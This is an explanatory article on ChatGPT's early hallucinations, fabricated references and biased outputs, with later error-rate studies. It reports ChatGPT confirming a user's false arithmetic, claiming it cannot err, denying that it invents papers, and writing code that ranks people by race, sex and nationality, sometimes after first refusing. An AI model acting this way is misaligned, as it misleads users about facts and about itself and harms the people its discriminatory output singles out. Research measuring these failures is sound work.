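# ChatGPT's early falsehoods, invented citations and biased answers after its November 2022 launch

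## The release, the first wrong answers and Altman's warning

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a computer program that replies in ordinary prose to whatever a person types. OpenAI, an American artificial intelligence company, released it to the public on 30 November 2022. It was free to use, and OpenAI called the release a "research preview", a public trial from which it hoped to learn the system's strengths and weaknesses. On 5 December, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, announced on Twitter that ChatGPT had passed one million users. Gernsbacher's *ChatGPT In the News* preserves that post along with other early reactions.

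Many of those users found that the answers could be badly wrong. Within two weeks they had posted examples of ChatGPT confidently making false statements, citing works that do not exist, and writing code that ranked people by race, sex and nationality. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, banned ChatGPT's answers on 5 December. On 10 December Altman wrote that it was a mistake to rely on the system for anything important.

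### How OpenAI built ChatGPT

ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write. The 2022 version came from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training early that year. An academic writing for the World Economic Forum (2023) called it a common misconception that such a program works as a kind of "super Google". The program writes plausible sentences, which may not be true.

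The first ChatGPT could not search the web, and its knowledge ended sometime in 2021, as Axios' *What ChatGPT can't do* noted in January 2023. It also had no way to tell readers where a statement came from, whereas a search engine shows the page behind a claim.

OpenAI turned the language model into a chatbot by training it further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people rank a model's answers, and developers adjust the model to produce more answers like the highest-ranked ones. OpenAI (2022) described the procedure in its launch post. It had already used RLHF, with slightly different data collection, to train InstructGPT, an earlier model that followed single written instructions.

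To train ChatGPT, OpenAI first had human trainers write conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, using suggestions from a model to help compose the assistant's side. OpenAI then converted InstructGPT's training data into dialogue and mixed it with these conversations. The model was trained to imitate the combined data, a step known as supervised fine-tuning.

Next, OpenAI randomly selected messages the chatbot had written in conversations with its trainers and had the model generate several alternatives to each. Trainers ranked the versions by quality. OpenAI used these rankings to build a reward model, a second program that scored replies by the trainers' standards. It then used an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization to adjust the chatbot so that its replies scored higher. OpenAI repeated this process several times.

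Training on dialogue changed how the model responded to users. The Decoder's *OpenAI founder warns against ChatGPT use for important matters* judged the text no better than what GPT-3.5 had produced since early 2022, and attributed the public's amazement to the dialogue, in which even a sloppily worded request now got a sensible response. OpenAI showcased a question about Christopher Columbus coming to the United States in 2015. InstructGPT had accepted the premise and described an excited Columbus enjoying his visit. ChatGPT pointed out that Columbus died in 1506 before imagining the trip. OpenAI credited RLHF with substantially reducing untruthful output.

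Another sample in the same launch post contains mistakes that OpenAI seems not to have noticed. A user pastes in a fragment of code and asks why an error never surfaces. ChatGPT's reply, written in the tone of a patient colleague, suggests that the program never closes a certain channel, which its parts use to pass messages to each other. But the fragment's second statement already tells the program to close that channel when the function ends. ChatGPT's suggested fix adds another line to close it and misspells the channel's name.

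### What OpenAI admitted at launch

OpenAI acknowledged the problem in its launch post, which lists five limitations. The first is that ChatGPT "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". Researchers call this hallucination, meaning that a language model presents a false statement as fact. Metz (2022), in *The New Chatbots Could Change the World. Can You Trust Them?*, explained the word to New York Times readers by comparing chatbots to a good storyteller, who reshapes old material into something new without regard for whether it is true.

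OpenAI said the fault was challenging to fix and gave three brief reasons, each of which is easier to understand with an invented example.

During reinforcement learning there was "currently no source of truth". A trainer might, for example, have to rank two replies about the year a bridge opened, one short and correct, the other longer, better organised and wrong by a decade. The procedure doesn't supply the right year, so unless the trainer looks it up, the longer reply may well win, and the reward model then gives high scores to similar replies. In its own list, OpenAI attributed ChatGPT's wordiness partly to trainers' preference for longer answers that look more comprehensive, which is evidence that something like this happened.

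Making a model more cautious reduces its wrong answers, but it also makes the model decline some questions that it can answer correctly. Suppose a model can correctly name the capitals of 90 countries out of 100 and guesses at the other ten. If trainers penalise every wrong guess, the model will more often reply that it does not know. Because it distinguishes its guesses from its reliable answers only imperfectly, it will also give that reply to some of the 90 questions that it could have answered correctly. OpenAI's researchers later argued that standard training and testing reward guessing, which shifts the same trade-off towards more wrong answers.

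The third difficulty is that the ideal answer depends on what the model learned from its training text, but trainers write the demonstrations from their own knowledge. A trainer who grew up in a small town might write an answer naming its mayor in 1970. If that name wasn't in the model's training text, imitation mostly teaches the model to answer questions about mayors with a name, and it will supply one for the next small town too. Conversely, a trainer who has never heard of some chemical compound might write "I don't know", which teaches a model that had the boiling point right to withhold it.

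The list also included ChatGPT's sensitivity to small changes in wording. It could claim not to know the answer to a question, then answer correctly when the question was rephrased. It was wordy and overused certain phrases. When a request was ambiguous, it usually guessed at the meaning when it should have asked. Although OpenAI had tried to train it to refuse inappropriate requests, it would sometimes follow harmful instructions or show bias.

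### The first wrong answers

The page where users typed carried a shortened form of this list, which included the warning that ChatGPT "may occasionally generate incorrect information". In the week of the launch, Mashable's *The ChatGPT chatbot from OpenAI is amazing, creative, and totally wrong* tested how often this happened, starting a fresh conversation for each question and keeping the first answer.

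The reporter asked what colour the Royal Marines' uniforms were during the Napoleonic Wars, and ChatGPT said dark blue. The correct answer was red. It also answered Guatemala to a somewhat complex geography question when the answer was Honduras. Asked for an animal whose common name is the same as its scientific name, such as the boa constrictor, ChatGPT gave "Pan troglodytes", then contradicted itself by adding that this is the chimpanzee. It also failed the old riddle about ferrying animals across a river in a rowboat. The fox must not be left alone with the chicken, but ChatGPT's solution left them alone together and later referred to two humans when the riddle has only one.

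The same reporter found that ChatGPT reliably answered simple questions, such as a country's capital or the height of a mountain, but made mistakes when a question combined facts or asked about them indirectly. A user who checks a few easy answers and finds them right may then trust its answers to harder questions too.

ChatGPT's arithmetic errors were worse, because anyone could see them. Casey Fiesler, whose exchange Gernsbacher transcribed, wanted to show how ChatGPT could help a student, and asked it for an algebra practice problem. It gave her the equation 2x + 5 = 15, whose solution is x = 5. Fiesler deliberately answered x = 4. ChatGPT declared this correct and explained that 2(4) + 5 equals 15, "which is a true statement", although the sum is 13. When Fiesler asked whether that was really so, ChatGPT confirmed it. It correctly gave 8 when she asked for 2(4) alone, but then confirmed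 that 8 + 5 = 15.

When then asked whether 8 + 5 "actually" equals 15, ChatGPT apologized and changed its answer to 13. The added word, or perhaps just another expression of doubt, had changed the answer, much as OpenAI's list suggested it could. When Fiesler asked why it had made the mistake, ChatGPT replied that it was "not capable of making mistakes". This was also a hallucination, about the program itself, and it contradicted the apology ChatGPT had just made.

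Other errors were harder to catch. In the MetaFilter discussion *ChatGPT* (2022), a commenter called gwint asked on 4 December for famous sculptures that remind the viewer of death. Several of the examples were good, but ChatGPT had added a skull to the base of one real and famous sculpture. gwint was at first surprised never to have noticed the skull. Aaron Margolis, a data scientist whom Metz interviewed, had ChatGPT chat as Mark Twain, and it wrote that the title frog in one of his short stories could talk. The frog cannot talk, but someone who has not read the story has no reason to doubt the claim.

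People posted these exchanges because they were striking, and nobody recorded how many correct answers came in between, so they can't show how often ChatGPT was wrong. A single screenshot is also weak evidence of how ChatGPT would answer the same question again. Communications of the ACM cautioned, alongside a set of similar failures, that ChatGPT is a probabilistic program and that a second try may produce the same answer, the correct one or a different wrong one. The closest thing to an error rate from those months is one expert's estimate that ChatGPT made things up 15% to 20% of the time, which Axios reported without naming the expert or giving a method. The figure is hard to interpret because the rate must depend heavily on what people ask.

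### Altman's warning

Altman posted about ChatGPT's limits on Saturday 10 December, after a week and a half of hype and mockery. He called it "incredibly limited" and warned that, because it did certain tasks well, people could come away with "a misleading impression of greatness". Newspapers picked up his warning that "it's a mistake to be relying on it for anything important right now". He said the company had "lots of work to do on robustness and truthfulness". He called the system great for creative inspiration, but said relying on it for factual queries was "not such a good idea".

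The technology news site VentureBeat compared these posts with what Altman had written on launch day. He had also mentioned "a lot of limitations" then, but wrote mostly about the future. He predicted helpful assistants that would soon "answer questions, and give advice", later programs that carry out tasks, and eventually programs that discover new knowledge. The two sets of posts are compatible, since one is a forecast and the other describes the present. But a million people were already using ChatGPT to answer questions and give advice, and on 10 December Altman told them that it was not ready for that. The Decoder suspected some clever management of expectations, but added that the warning was true.

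Altman's warning repeated, in substance, the top item on OpenAI's own list of limitations, which said ChatGPT "may occasionally generate incorrect information." He added the practical advice not to rely on it for anything important, which OpenAI's wording had left users to work out for themselves. It is fair to ask why this plainer advice came ten days after the release, and on Altman's Twitter account.

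OpenAI justified releasing so unreliable a system by citing its policy of "iterative deployment", which means releasing imperfect systems in stages and correcting them based on user reports. In the launch post, OpenAI argued that lessons from its earlier models GPT-3 and Codex had shaped ChatGPT's safeguards, and that an accessible public version would reveal problems "that we are not already aware of". Users could report bad outputs from within the interface, and a feedback contest offered up to $500 in credits for OpenAI's programming service. The company particularly wanted reports of harmful outputs that could occur in ordinary use, when nobody was trying to provoke them.

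Two writers in Communications of the ACM had spent years designing tests to expose the limits of language models. They admitted that they had only scratched the surface, and that people across the internet were now running similar experiments, often more creative than their own. These people were more numerous and had more varied interests than any group of testers a laboratory could have hired.

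But the public had not quite volunteered to test ChatGPT. People who came for homework help or medical advice were using an experimental system for their own affairs, and those who received its text second-hand never saw the warning on the page. Metz reported that Google, by contrast, let only a limited number of outsiders use LaMDA, its conversational model, and that Meta had recently taken down a public preview of its model Galactica because it kept generating incorrect and biased information. VentureBeat thought OpenAI was clearly using the public's experiments to gather human feedback for its next model, GPT-4.

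How far the policy excuses the errors depends on whether users' reports could correct them, and the record of the first two weeks is mixed. Anybody can report that 8 + 5 is not 15, but a user who does not know the sculpture will be pleased with the answer about its skull and may well rate it highly. For errors of that kind, public feedback lacks a source of truth, a defect OpenAI had already named in its own training. Users are therefore least likely to report the errors most likely to mislead them. OpenAI could learn a good deal from the reports about where ChatGPT went wrong, but it had written down that ChatGPT made errors, and broadly why, before the first user signed in.

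### Reliance and error rates since 2022

OpenAI had promised regular updates and released the first on 15 December 2022, but ChatGPT still made mistakes. *To err is neural*, a post on the forum LessWrong, documents several errors in basic arithmetic from the updated version on 21 and 22 December. By February 2023, *A Categorical Archive of ChatGPT Failures* had sorted examples into eleven categories as a baseline for judging later models, with the caution that some failures might no longer occur in newer versions.

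By August 2025 Altman expected people to rely on ChatGPT for important things, which he had told them not to do in 2022. Galbraith, in *OpenAI's Altman admits the way people might use ChatGPT makes him "uneasy"*, quoted a post in which Altman imagined a future where many people trust ChatGPT's advice "for their most important decisions". Altman wrote that this could be great but that "it makes me uneasy", and that to some degree it was coming anyway. He was now less concerned about false statements than about dependence and users in a fragile state of mind.

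Meanwhile, OpenAI was inviting some of that reliance. In the same month it launched GPT-5, a new model for ChatGPT, and promoted it for uses including health advice. According to OpenAI's figures, reported in *OpenAI says GPT-5 hallucinates less* (2025), 9.6% of GPT-5's claims were incorrect, compared with 12.9% for its predecessor, GPT-4o. Responses with at least one major factual error fell by 44%. The article concluded that roughly one response in ten could contain a hallucination, but the 9.6% is a share of claims, not responses. A response usually contains several claims, so the share of responses with an error is likely to be higher.

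Later figures show how much the unit matters. AIGazine, summarising OpenAI's report on GPT-5.2, gave these rates for the "Thinking" versions, which do extra reasoning before they answer:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

For GPT-5.2 Thinking, one claim in 125 was wrong, but about one response in 17 contained a major error. The middle row shows that a newer model is not always more accurate. OpenAI ran the test itself on prompts that imitate real ChatGPT conversations, and another AI model graded the responses. These results can't be compared with the 15% to 20% figure from January 2023, which did not come from any known test.

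These rates are also probably better than what most people see. In a report on an August 2026 update, OpenAI said the vast majority of use happens at the lowest reasoning settings, so it runs its safety tests there. For the faster kind of model, only a relative figure is available. FeedBagel's *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%* repeated the company's claim, which covers prompts where an error would have serious consequences. The reduction is good news, but a patient can't work out from it how often the answers are wrong.

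The GPT-6 models followed in September 2026. In *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*, OpenAI presented the two cheaper models as sharing the flagship GPT-6 Astra's advances in factuality. Its safety report of 7 October, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), has separate sections on hallucinations, health and performance in cases that users had flagged. The last section uses problems found through iterative deployment as a routine test.

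*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how often current models fail on questions that people find easy. The Google team started from widely shared social-media posts of elementary AI blunders, similar to the screenshots of December 2022. They then wrote new questions and kept only those that at least one of five recent models got wrong at least once in four tries. The finished test has 544 questions, in groups of four close variants. Because the questions were deliberately selected to expose weak spots, the scores are not an error rate for everyday use.

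The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated tries and variants of a question, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. Much of a drop like that comes from requiring several correct answers in a row, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four in a row right only about 89% of the time. Visual perception tasks, which the text-only ChatGPT of 2022 was never given, accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Only three of the question groups test basic arithmetic.

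The same paper opens with AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow equations, and contrasts it with simple tasks that current models can still fail. The unevenness that Mashable's reporter encountered remains, though those particular mistakes are gone. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on the exam, with 92.4% on the stricter measure.

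## References to works that do not exist

ChatGPT's early errors included fabricated citations, which are references to works that do not exist. These were particularly damaging because careful readers rely on references to catch other errors. Giving a real book the wrong author is a milder fault, since the reader can still find the book.

### The early cases

In December 2022 msravi, a user of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, asked ChatGPT for references on the mathematics of lists. *ChatGPT produces made-up nonexistent references*, msravi's account of the exchange, describes getting five titles, each with an author and a web link. msravi had found little on Google and was pleased with the list until discovering that none of the five works existed. ChatGPT attributed one of them, *Introduction to the Mathematics of Lists*, to Peter J. Cameron, a real mathematician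 who never wrote such a book, and gave it a link in the style of Cambridge University Press.

The fifth link did open a paper on ResearchGate, a site where researchers share their work, but it was about grain mixes for subgrade layers, a civil engineering topic. A ResearchGate address contains a number and a title, and the site uses only the number to find the paper. ChatGPT had written an address in the right format, and its number happened to belong to a different paper.

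Another user who tried the same prompt got a refusal stating that ChatGPT had no access to academic references. Others in the thread pointed out that earlier messages in a conversation affect the reply. When a commenter asked for books on urban history, most of the books ChatGPT listed did not exist. *The City: A Global History* did exist, but ChatGPT gave the wrong author.

The AI Incident Database, which catalogues harms from AI systems, includes the thread as one of four reports under entry 464, *ChatGPT Provided Non-Existent Citations and Links when Prompted by Users*. It dates the incident to the day of ChatGPT's release and lists ChatGPT's users as the people harmed.

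WHYY's *A new AI chatbot might do your homework for you* describes a more deliberate test by Teresa Kubacka, a data scientist in Zurich with a doctorate in physics. She asked ChatGPT about a "cycloidal inverted electromagnon", a phenomenon she had made up, to see whether it would recognise that there was no such thing. ChatGPT explained the phenomenon and cited sources, and the answer was so specific that Kubacka checked whether the phenomenon might be real. The citations named well-known physicists, but the publications did not exist. Because Kubacka had invented the phenomenon, she knew there was no genuine source that ChatGPT could have found, not even an obscure one, as a missing book on lists might be.

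Meta had similar trouble weeks earlier with Galactica, its language model for scientists, and withdrew the public demo on 17 November 2022, after three days. OpenAI kept ChatGPT online, perhaps partly because it had offered a more general product. Scientists can hardly use a tool that makes up the literature, but many people were asking ChatGPT for things that don't need references, such as poems.

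In January 2023 ChatGPT took back an invented study when a specialist questioned it. Davis (2023), in *Did ChatGPT Just Lie To Me?*, asked whether tweets increase citations to scientific articles, a subject he had studied since graduate school. ChatGPT replied that the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) had found 9% more citations for articles that people tweeted about. Davis had never heard of the study. He searched for 20 minutes, then asked an editor at *Science*, the association's journal, who did not know of it either. When Davis asked for the source, ChatGPT apologised and said it could find no such study. It attributed this to the 2021 limit on its knowledge, though that limit would hardly explain why it had invented one.

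This version of ChatGPT could not look anything up, so it had not checked anything before apologizing, although the apology read as if it had. When a commenter under Davis's article challenged it over several nonexistent papers, it insisted that it never made papers up. In msravi's thread, a programmer told ChatGPT that some apparently correct code contained a mistake. ChatGPT agreed, explained the mistake and returned identical code as the correction. Users could therefore learn very little about whether a work existed from whether ChatGPT defended or withdrew the reference.

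### Why the references looked real

Kubacka also commented on Davis's article, suggesting that ChatGPT referred to the AAAS because such references often occur in text of this kind. Its invented references usually combined real parts in this way. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, checked the references in 84 short papers that they had ChatGPT write. Only 2% of the citations to fabricated articles named a fabricated journal. A reader who recognised the journal, and perhaps the author, would have had little reason to doubt the title.

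A link did not guarantee that a reference was real. With GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, 18% of the fabricated references included a link, compared with 5% of the real ones. Fabricated citations also appeared outside scholarship. Another programmer in msravi's thread reported that Copilot, an AI programming assistant, had added a note about a bug and cited a Stack Overflow post on it, but neither the post nor the bug seemed to exist.

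### A statistical explanation

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a two-part explanation, with one part for each stage of training. Three of the four authors work at OpenAI.

In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and nobody labels the sentences as true or false. Kalai and colleagues compare writing a valid statement with what looks like an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. In their set-up, half the statements are valid and half are errors chosen at random. They prove that a model which is bad at judging must also make errors when it writes:

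err ≥ 2 × err_judge − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of errors in what the model writes, and err_judge is its error rate as a judge. |V| is the number of valid statements, and |E| is the number of plausible errors. The ratio is small when there are many ways to be wrong, as with a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates. The last term, δ, measures a mismatch between the probabilities the model assigns and those of its training text. Pretraining tends to make δ small.

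OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares the problem to labelling photographs of pets with the pets' birthdays. No program could learn to do this reliably, because birthdays, unlike spelling, follow no pattern that a model can learn.

To estimate how many such facts a model has missed, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose the training text gives birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of these are for people whose birthday appears only once. The method uses that 20% share to estimate how often a further mention would concern somebody new. The model would give that person's true birthday no higher probability than any other date. If it states a date as readily as its training text does, it should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

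The second stage, post-training, includes RLHF and could teach the model to say that it does not know. But developers judge their progress by tests, and most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, so a model that always guesses scores higher than one that abstains when unsure. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for abstaining.

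Their remedy is to tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold t, and to deduct t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.75 the deduction is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. The 10% guess now scores 0.1 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.6 on average, so the model does better to abstain. An answer with a 75% chance of being right breaks even, and one with an 80% chance gains 0.2. (The 2025 paper prints the deduction as 2, a slip that the 2026 version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, corrects.)

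The ranking of two small OpenAI models depends on whether wrong answers lose points. In OpenAI's results on a test of short factual questions, o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The older model ranks higher on accuracy alone, but if a correct answer earns a point and a wrong answer loses one, o4-mini scores −51 per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4.

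The 2026 paper tests the remedy on models from four companies, using 4,326 questions. Each model answered twice, then compared its answers and abstained if they disagreed. This cut GPT-5's errors but also lowered its accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the researchers stated a one-point penalty in the question and applied it, the same procedure raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30.

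### Objections to the explanation

The first part explains invented birthdays better than invented references. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) opens with the problem of invented article titles, but concludes that pretraining gives no statistical reason to invent references, because publications tend to appear more than once in the training text. The 2025 paper allows for other causes, including a model too weak to capture what its training text contains. That seems the likelier cause when a chatbot invents a title for an author whose publications are widely available on the web. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, and all three got it wrong.

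The second part emphasizes tests, but RLHF can also reward a confident wrong answer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists both the scoring of tests and rewards for wordiness and confidence as causes of hallucination. Walters and Wilder also suspected that people's preference for confident answers had shaped ChatGPT's. Changing the tests would not change that preference.

Researchers also disagree about whether hallucination is inevitable. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* argues that basic limits guarantee some hallucination and that bad scoring increases it. OpenAI replies that a model can always abstain. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that answers questions using a database and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. This shows that hallucination is avoidable in principle, but few people would want to use that program.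 A useful assistant has to answer some questions without being certain, and the practical dispute is over how many.

Stating the penalty for a wrong answer is not enough either. In the 2026 experiment, all four models scored below zero when the penalty was 3 or 9 points and they did not compare two answers first. They would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. A limitation noted in the 2026 paper is that real users rarely say how confident they want an answer to be.

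### Early measurements

In the first week of April 2023, Walters and Wilder asked GPT-3.5 and the newer GPT-4 to write papers on the same 42 topics, each about 2,000 words long with at least five scholarly sources. The topics were typical of those American first-year students write about, such as the purpose of Stonehenge or the effects of Brexit. They then searched for all 636 cited works in databases, library catalogues and publishers' websites, and counted a work as real if its title and authors roughly matched a work they found.

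| Type of work | GPT-3.5: fabricated | GPT-4: fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 73% of 128 | 18% of 255 |
| Books | 23% of 78 | 8% of 126 |
| Book chapters | 70% of 10 | 70% of 23 |
| Websites | 50% of 6 | 10% of 10 |
| All works | 55% of 222 | 18% of 414 |

GPT-4 fabricated a much smaller share of its references than GPT-3.5, but it cited nearly twice as many works, so the average number of fabricated ones per paper fell only from about 2.9 to 1.8. Of the references to real works, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's had a substantive error, most often in a date, volume or page number. One GPT-3.5 paper included a warning that its bibliography entries were samples and not actual sources.

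Other studies from the period found very different rates of invented references. Walters and Wilder collected six, with rates from 17% in a study of medicine to 94% in a study of geography that had only 18 references. Dolan (2024), in *ChatGPT hallucinates fake but plausible scientific citations at a staggering rate*, reported rates from 6% to 60% across the subfields of psychology alone.

Some of this variation must come from the field, since the standard works of a large subject appear more often in a model's training data than those of a small one. The type of source also matters, as the book chapters show. Asking for a fixed number of references probably encourages invention once the model can produce no more real ones, although 12 of the 42 GPT-3.5 papers had fewer than five. Definitions also differ, as the 17% in medicine covers only journal articles and would be as much as 23% with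 chapters and websites included.

### What web search changed

A chatbot that can search the web should not need to invent references, because it can find a paper's record and copy it. Kalai and colleagues warn that search does not fully solve the problem, because the usual scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, tested the paid version of ChatGPT in February and March 2026. Five medical students each asked it the same 70 questions about orthopaedic treatment and requested references. It gave 2,736 references, of which 195 (7.1%) were fabricated and fewer than half were correct in every detail. Only 28 of the 350 replies contained no faulty references.

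Web search was available in these tests, but its use was left to ChatGPT and nobody recorded whether it was used. The result therefore describes the product as a doctor might use it, but cannot show how much search helped. The 7.1% may also be somewhat too high, because Bernstein and colleagues counted any study missing from PubMed, the main medical index, as fabricated. An earlier study found a similar rate of 7.9% for GPT-4o mini, but the similarity means little because the questions and settings differed.

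The remaining errors resembled those of 2022. ChatGPT blended the titles of similar studies and gave index numbers that were off by a digit or two. It seemed to make fewer errors with well-known studies that had distinctive titles. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* reports that GPT-4o also made errors with numbers, giving the wrong digital identifier in 36% of its references to real journal articles. Bernstein and colleagues did not check whether the real studies supported what ChatGPT said, so a reference they counted as fully correct could still be useless to a doctor.

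### Invented works in papers and courts

Many researchers have evidently pasted such references into their own papers. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), mainly from Cornell, UCLA and Berkeley, estimate that 146,932 hallucinated citations entered four large collections of papers in 2025. They did not identify every one of these individually.

Zhao and colleagues extracted 111 million references from 2.5 million papers on the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and in PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles. A program looked up each title in two large databases and matched 95.1% of them. Further cleaning removed items such as news articles and repaired garbled titles, leaving 1.54% unmatched. The researchers then searched for those in Google Scholar. Some genuine references always fail such a search, but the share that failed was fairly stable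 until late 2022 and then rose. They attributed the rise above the earlier level to language models.

By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers the social sciences and law. The annual total assumes that the trend up to August continued to December, and the PubMed Central part is based on a 10% sample.

The rise in failed lookups appeared in four collections whose references were extracted in different ways, and it was larger in papers whose wording showed signs of AI use. This makes a cause other than AI less likely, though still possible in principle. The estimate may well be too low, because Zhao and colleagues accepted a title as real if several papers cited it consistently, so they would have counted an invented title as real if enough authors had copied it. They found a growing number of Google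 Scholar entries that exist only because other papers cite them.

The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI search and research assistants, which were expected to solve the problem, may have caused the rise by making it easy to collect references without reading them. Most affected papers had only a few nonexistent references among many real ones. Reviewers rarely caught them, and 85% of those in a sample of bioRxiv preprints remained in the published article.

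Computational linguists, who study language models, have the same problem. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at three of the field's main conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them from the most recent meeting. An analysis by Nature's news team and a screening company suggests that at least tens of thousands of publications from 2025 contain invalid references generated by AI. Retraction Watch reported in March 2026 on an article in a Springer journal whose author, when challenged, supplied a new reference list with more nonexistent works.

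An early example in court was *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a passenger sued an airline in New York over an injury. The passenger's lawyers filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it had answered yes. The airline's lawyers could not find the decisions, and the judge fined the passenger's two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

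Zhao and colleagues expect invented material to be more common and harder to detect in legal filings than in science, which has better indexes. That seems doubtful for case citations, because lawyers have good databases of court decisions and the other side has a strong reason to look up each case. Invented citations are therefore more likely to be caught, but lawyers have still filed them. In April 2026 the *New York Times* reported that Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading American law firm, had blamed AI hallucinations for errors in a court filing.

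## Steven Piantadosi's posts and other examples of bias

Some of ChatGPT's early answers gave rules for judging people by race, sex or nationality. The best-known examples came from Steven Piantadosi, a cognitive scientist who runs the computation and language lab at the University of California, Berkeley. He posted a series of screenshots on Twitter on 4 December 2022. In his opening post, quoted by the New Statesman, he called ChatGPT "amazing and impressive" but said that OpenAI had "not come close to addressing the problem of bias".

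### The programs and the song

Piantadosi asked ChatGPT to write short Python programs. One was meant to check whether someone would be a good scientist, based on a description of their race and gender. ChatGPT wrote a program that only white males would pass.

Reports differ on whom the code accepted. Alba wrote in *OpenAI Chatbot Spits Out Biased Musings, Despite Guardrails* (Bloomberg, 2022) that it accepted white or Asian men. The Daily Beast's *OpenAI's Impressive New Chatbot Isn't Immune to Racism* (2022) and the New Statesman reported that it accepted only white men, as did *A Categorical Archive of ChatGPT Failures*, which reprints a screenshot of the answer. The version that spread therefore probably accepted only white men. Piantadosi told The Daily Beast that the output varied between tries, so Alba may have been describing a different version.

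The Intercept, an American news site, reported that ChatGPT also wrote a program to decide whether a person should be tortured, and that the program answered yes for people from North Korea, Syria or Iran. The Daily Beast described a third answer, in which a child's life should not be saved if the child was an African American male.

The Intercept's reporter tried similar requests and published the results on 8 December. Asked for code to find which air travellers were a security risk, ChatGPT wrote a program that gave higher scores to Syrians, Iraqis, Afghans and North Koreans, and to anyone who had visited those countries. It added two fictional examples. John Smith, a 25-year-old American who had been to Syria and Iraq, scored 3, a "moderate" threat. Ali Mohammad, aged 35, scored higher, at 4, because he was Syrian.

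The reporter also asked which houses of worship the authorities should watch. ChatGPT's code picked out congregations with links to Islamic extremist groups, as well as any congregation in Syria, Iraq, Iran, Afghanistan or Yemen.

ChatGPT sometimes refused to write the traveller program, saying that it would be discriminatory and violate people's rights. When the reporter repeated the request, it wrote the code.

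Alba quoted song lyrics that ChatGPT wrote for another user, in which a woman in a lab coat is "probably just there to clean the floor", while a man in one probably has the knowledge and skills the listener is looking for. The Daily Beast mentions a request for a 1980s-style rap about recognising a good scientist by race and gender, which probably produced these lines.

### Where the answers came from

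Melanie Mitchell, who studies artificial intelligence at the Santa Fe Institute, told Alba that systems like ChatGPT make "massive statistical associations among words and phrases" and rely on them when they write. If many news stories in the training text mention Syria near the word "terrorist", a model asked to list dangerous countries will tend to write "Syria", even though nobody programmed it to.

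Some of these associations come from official practice as well as from online abuse. The Intercept pointed to ATLAS, a tool that the US Department of Homeland Security uses to look for people whose citizenship it might revoke. ATLAS takes national origin into account. Hannah Bloch-Wehba, a law professor, warned The Intercept's reporter that people may accept such a judgment more readily from a machine because it looks objective.

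OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse inappropriate requests, and it refused when The Daily Beast asked for a racist joke. But a model learns to refuse from examples, and it may still comply when the same prejudice appears in a request that looks like routine programming.

Researchers disagree about how much the training text is to blame. Maya Ackerman, a computer scientist interviewed by The Story Exchange, said that models reflect the world "like a mirror". Piantadosi agreed that the internet has a lot of vile text, but told The Daily Beast that engineers make "a million choices" about a model's design and testing, and that companies choose how to market and release it. So even if the prejudice came from the text, OpenAI decided how thoroughly to look for it before the launch.

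### What the screenshots prove

One could object that Piantadosi's scientist prompt invited a biased answer. It supplied only race and gender, so any program that separated good scientists from bad ones had to use those traits. Like the screenshots of wrong answers, these examples don't show how often ChatGPT gave such answers, and The Intercept called its own experiments erratic.

But the prompt did not say which race or gender should pass. ChatGPT supplied "white" and "male", just as it supplied the countries in the traveller program. It could have written code that gave everyone the same result, or refused. The posts are good evidence that the model had learned these associations and that its safeguards could miss them. We can learn very little from the posts about how often ordinary requests would produce such bias. Piantadosi does not seem to have been trying to measure that. He told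 The Daily Beast that he wanted "something simple that would show what biases the model has".

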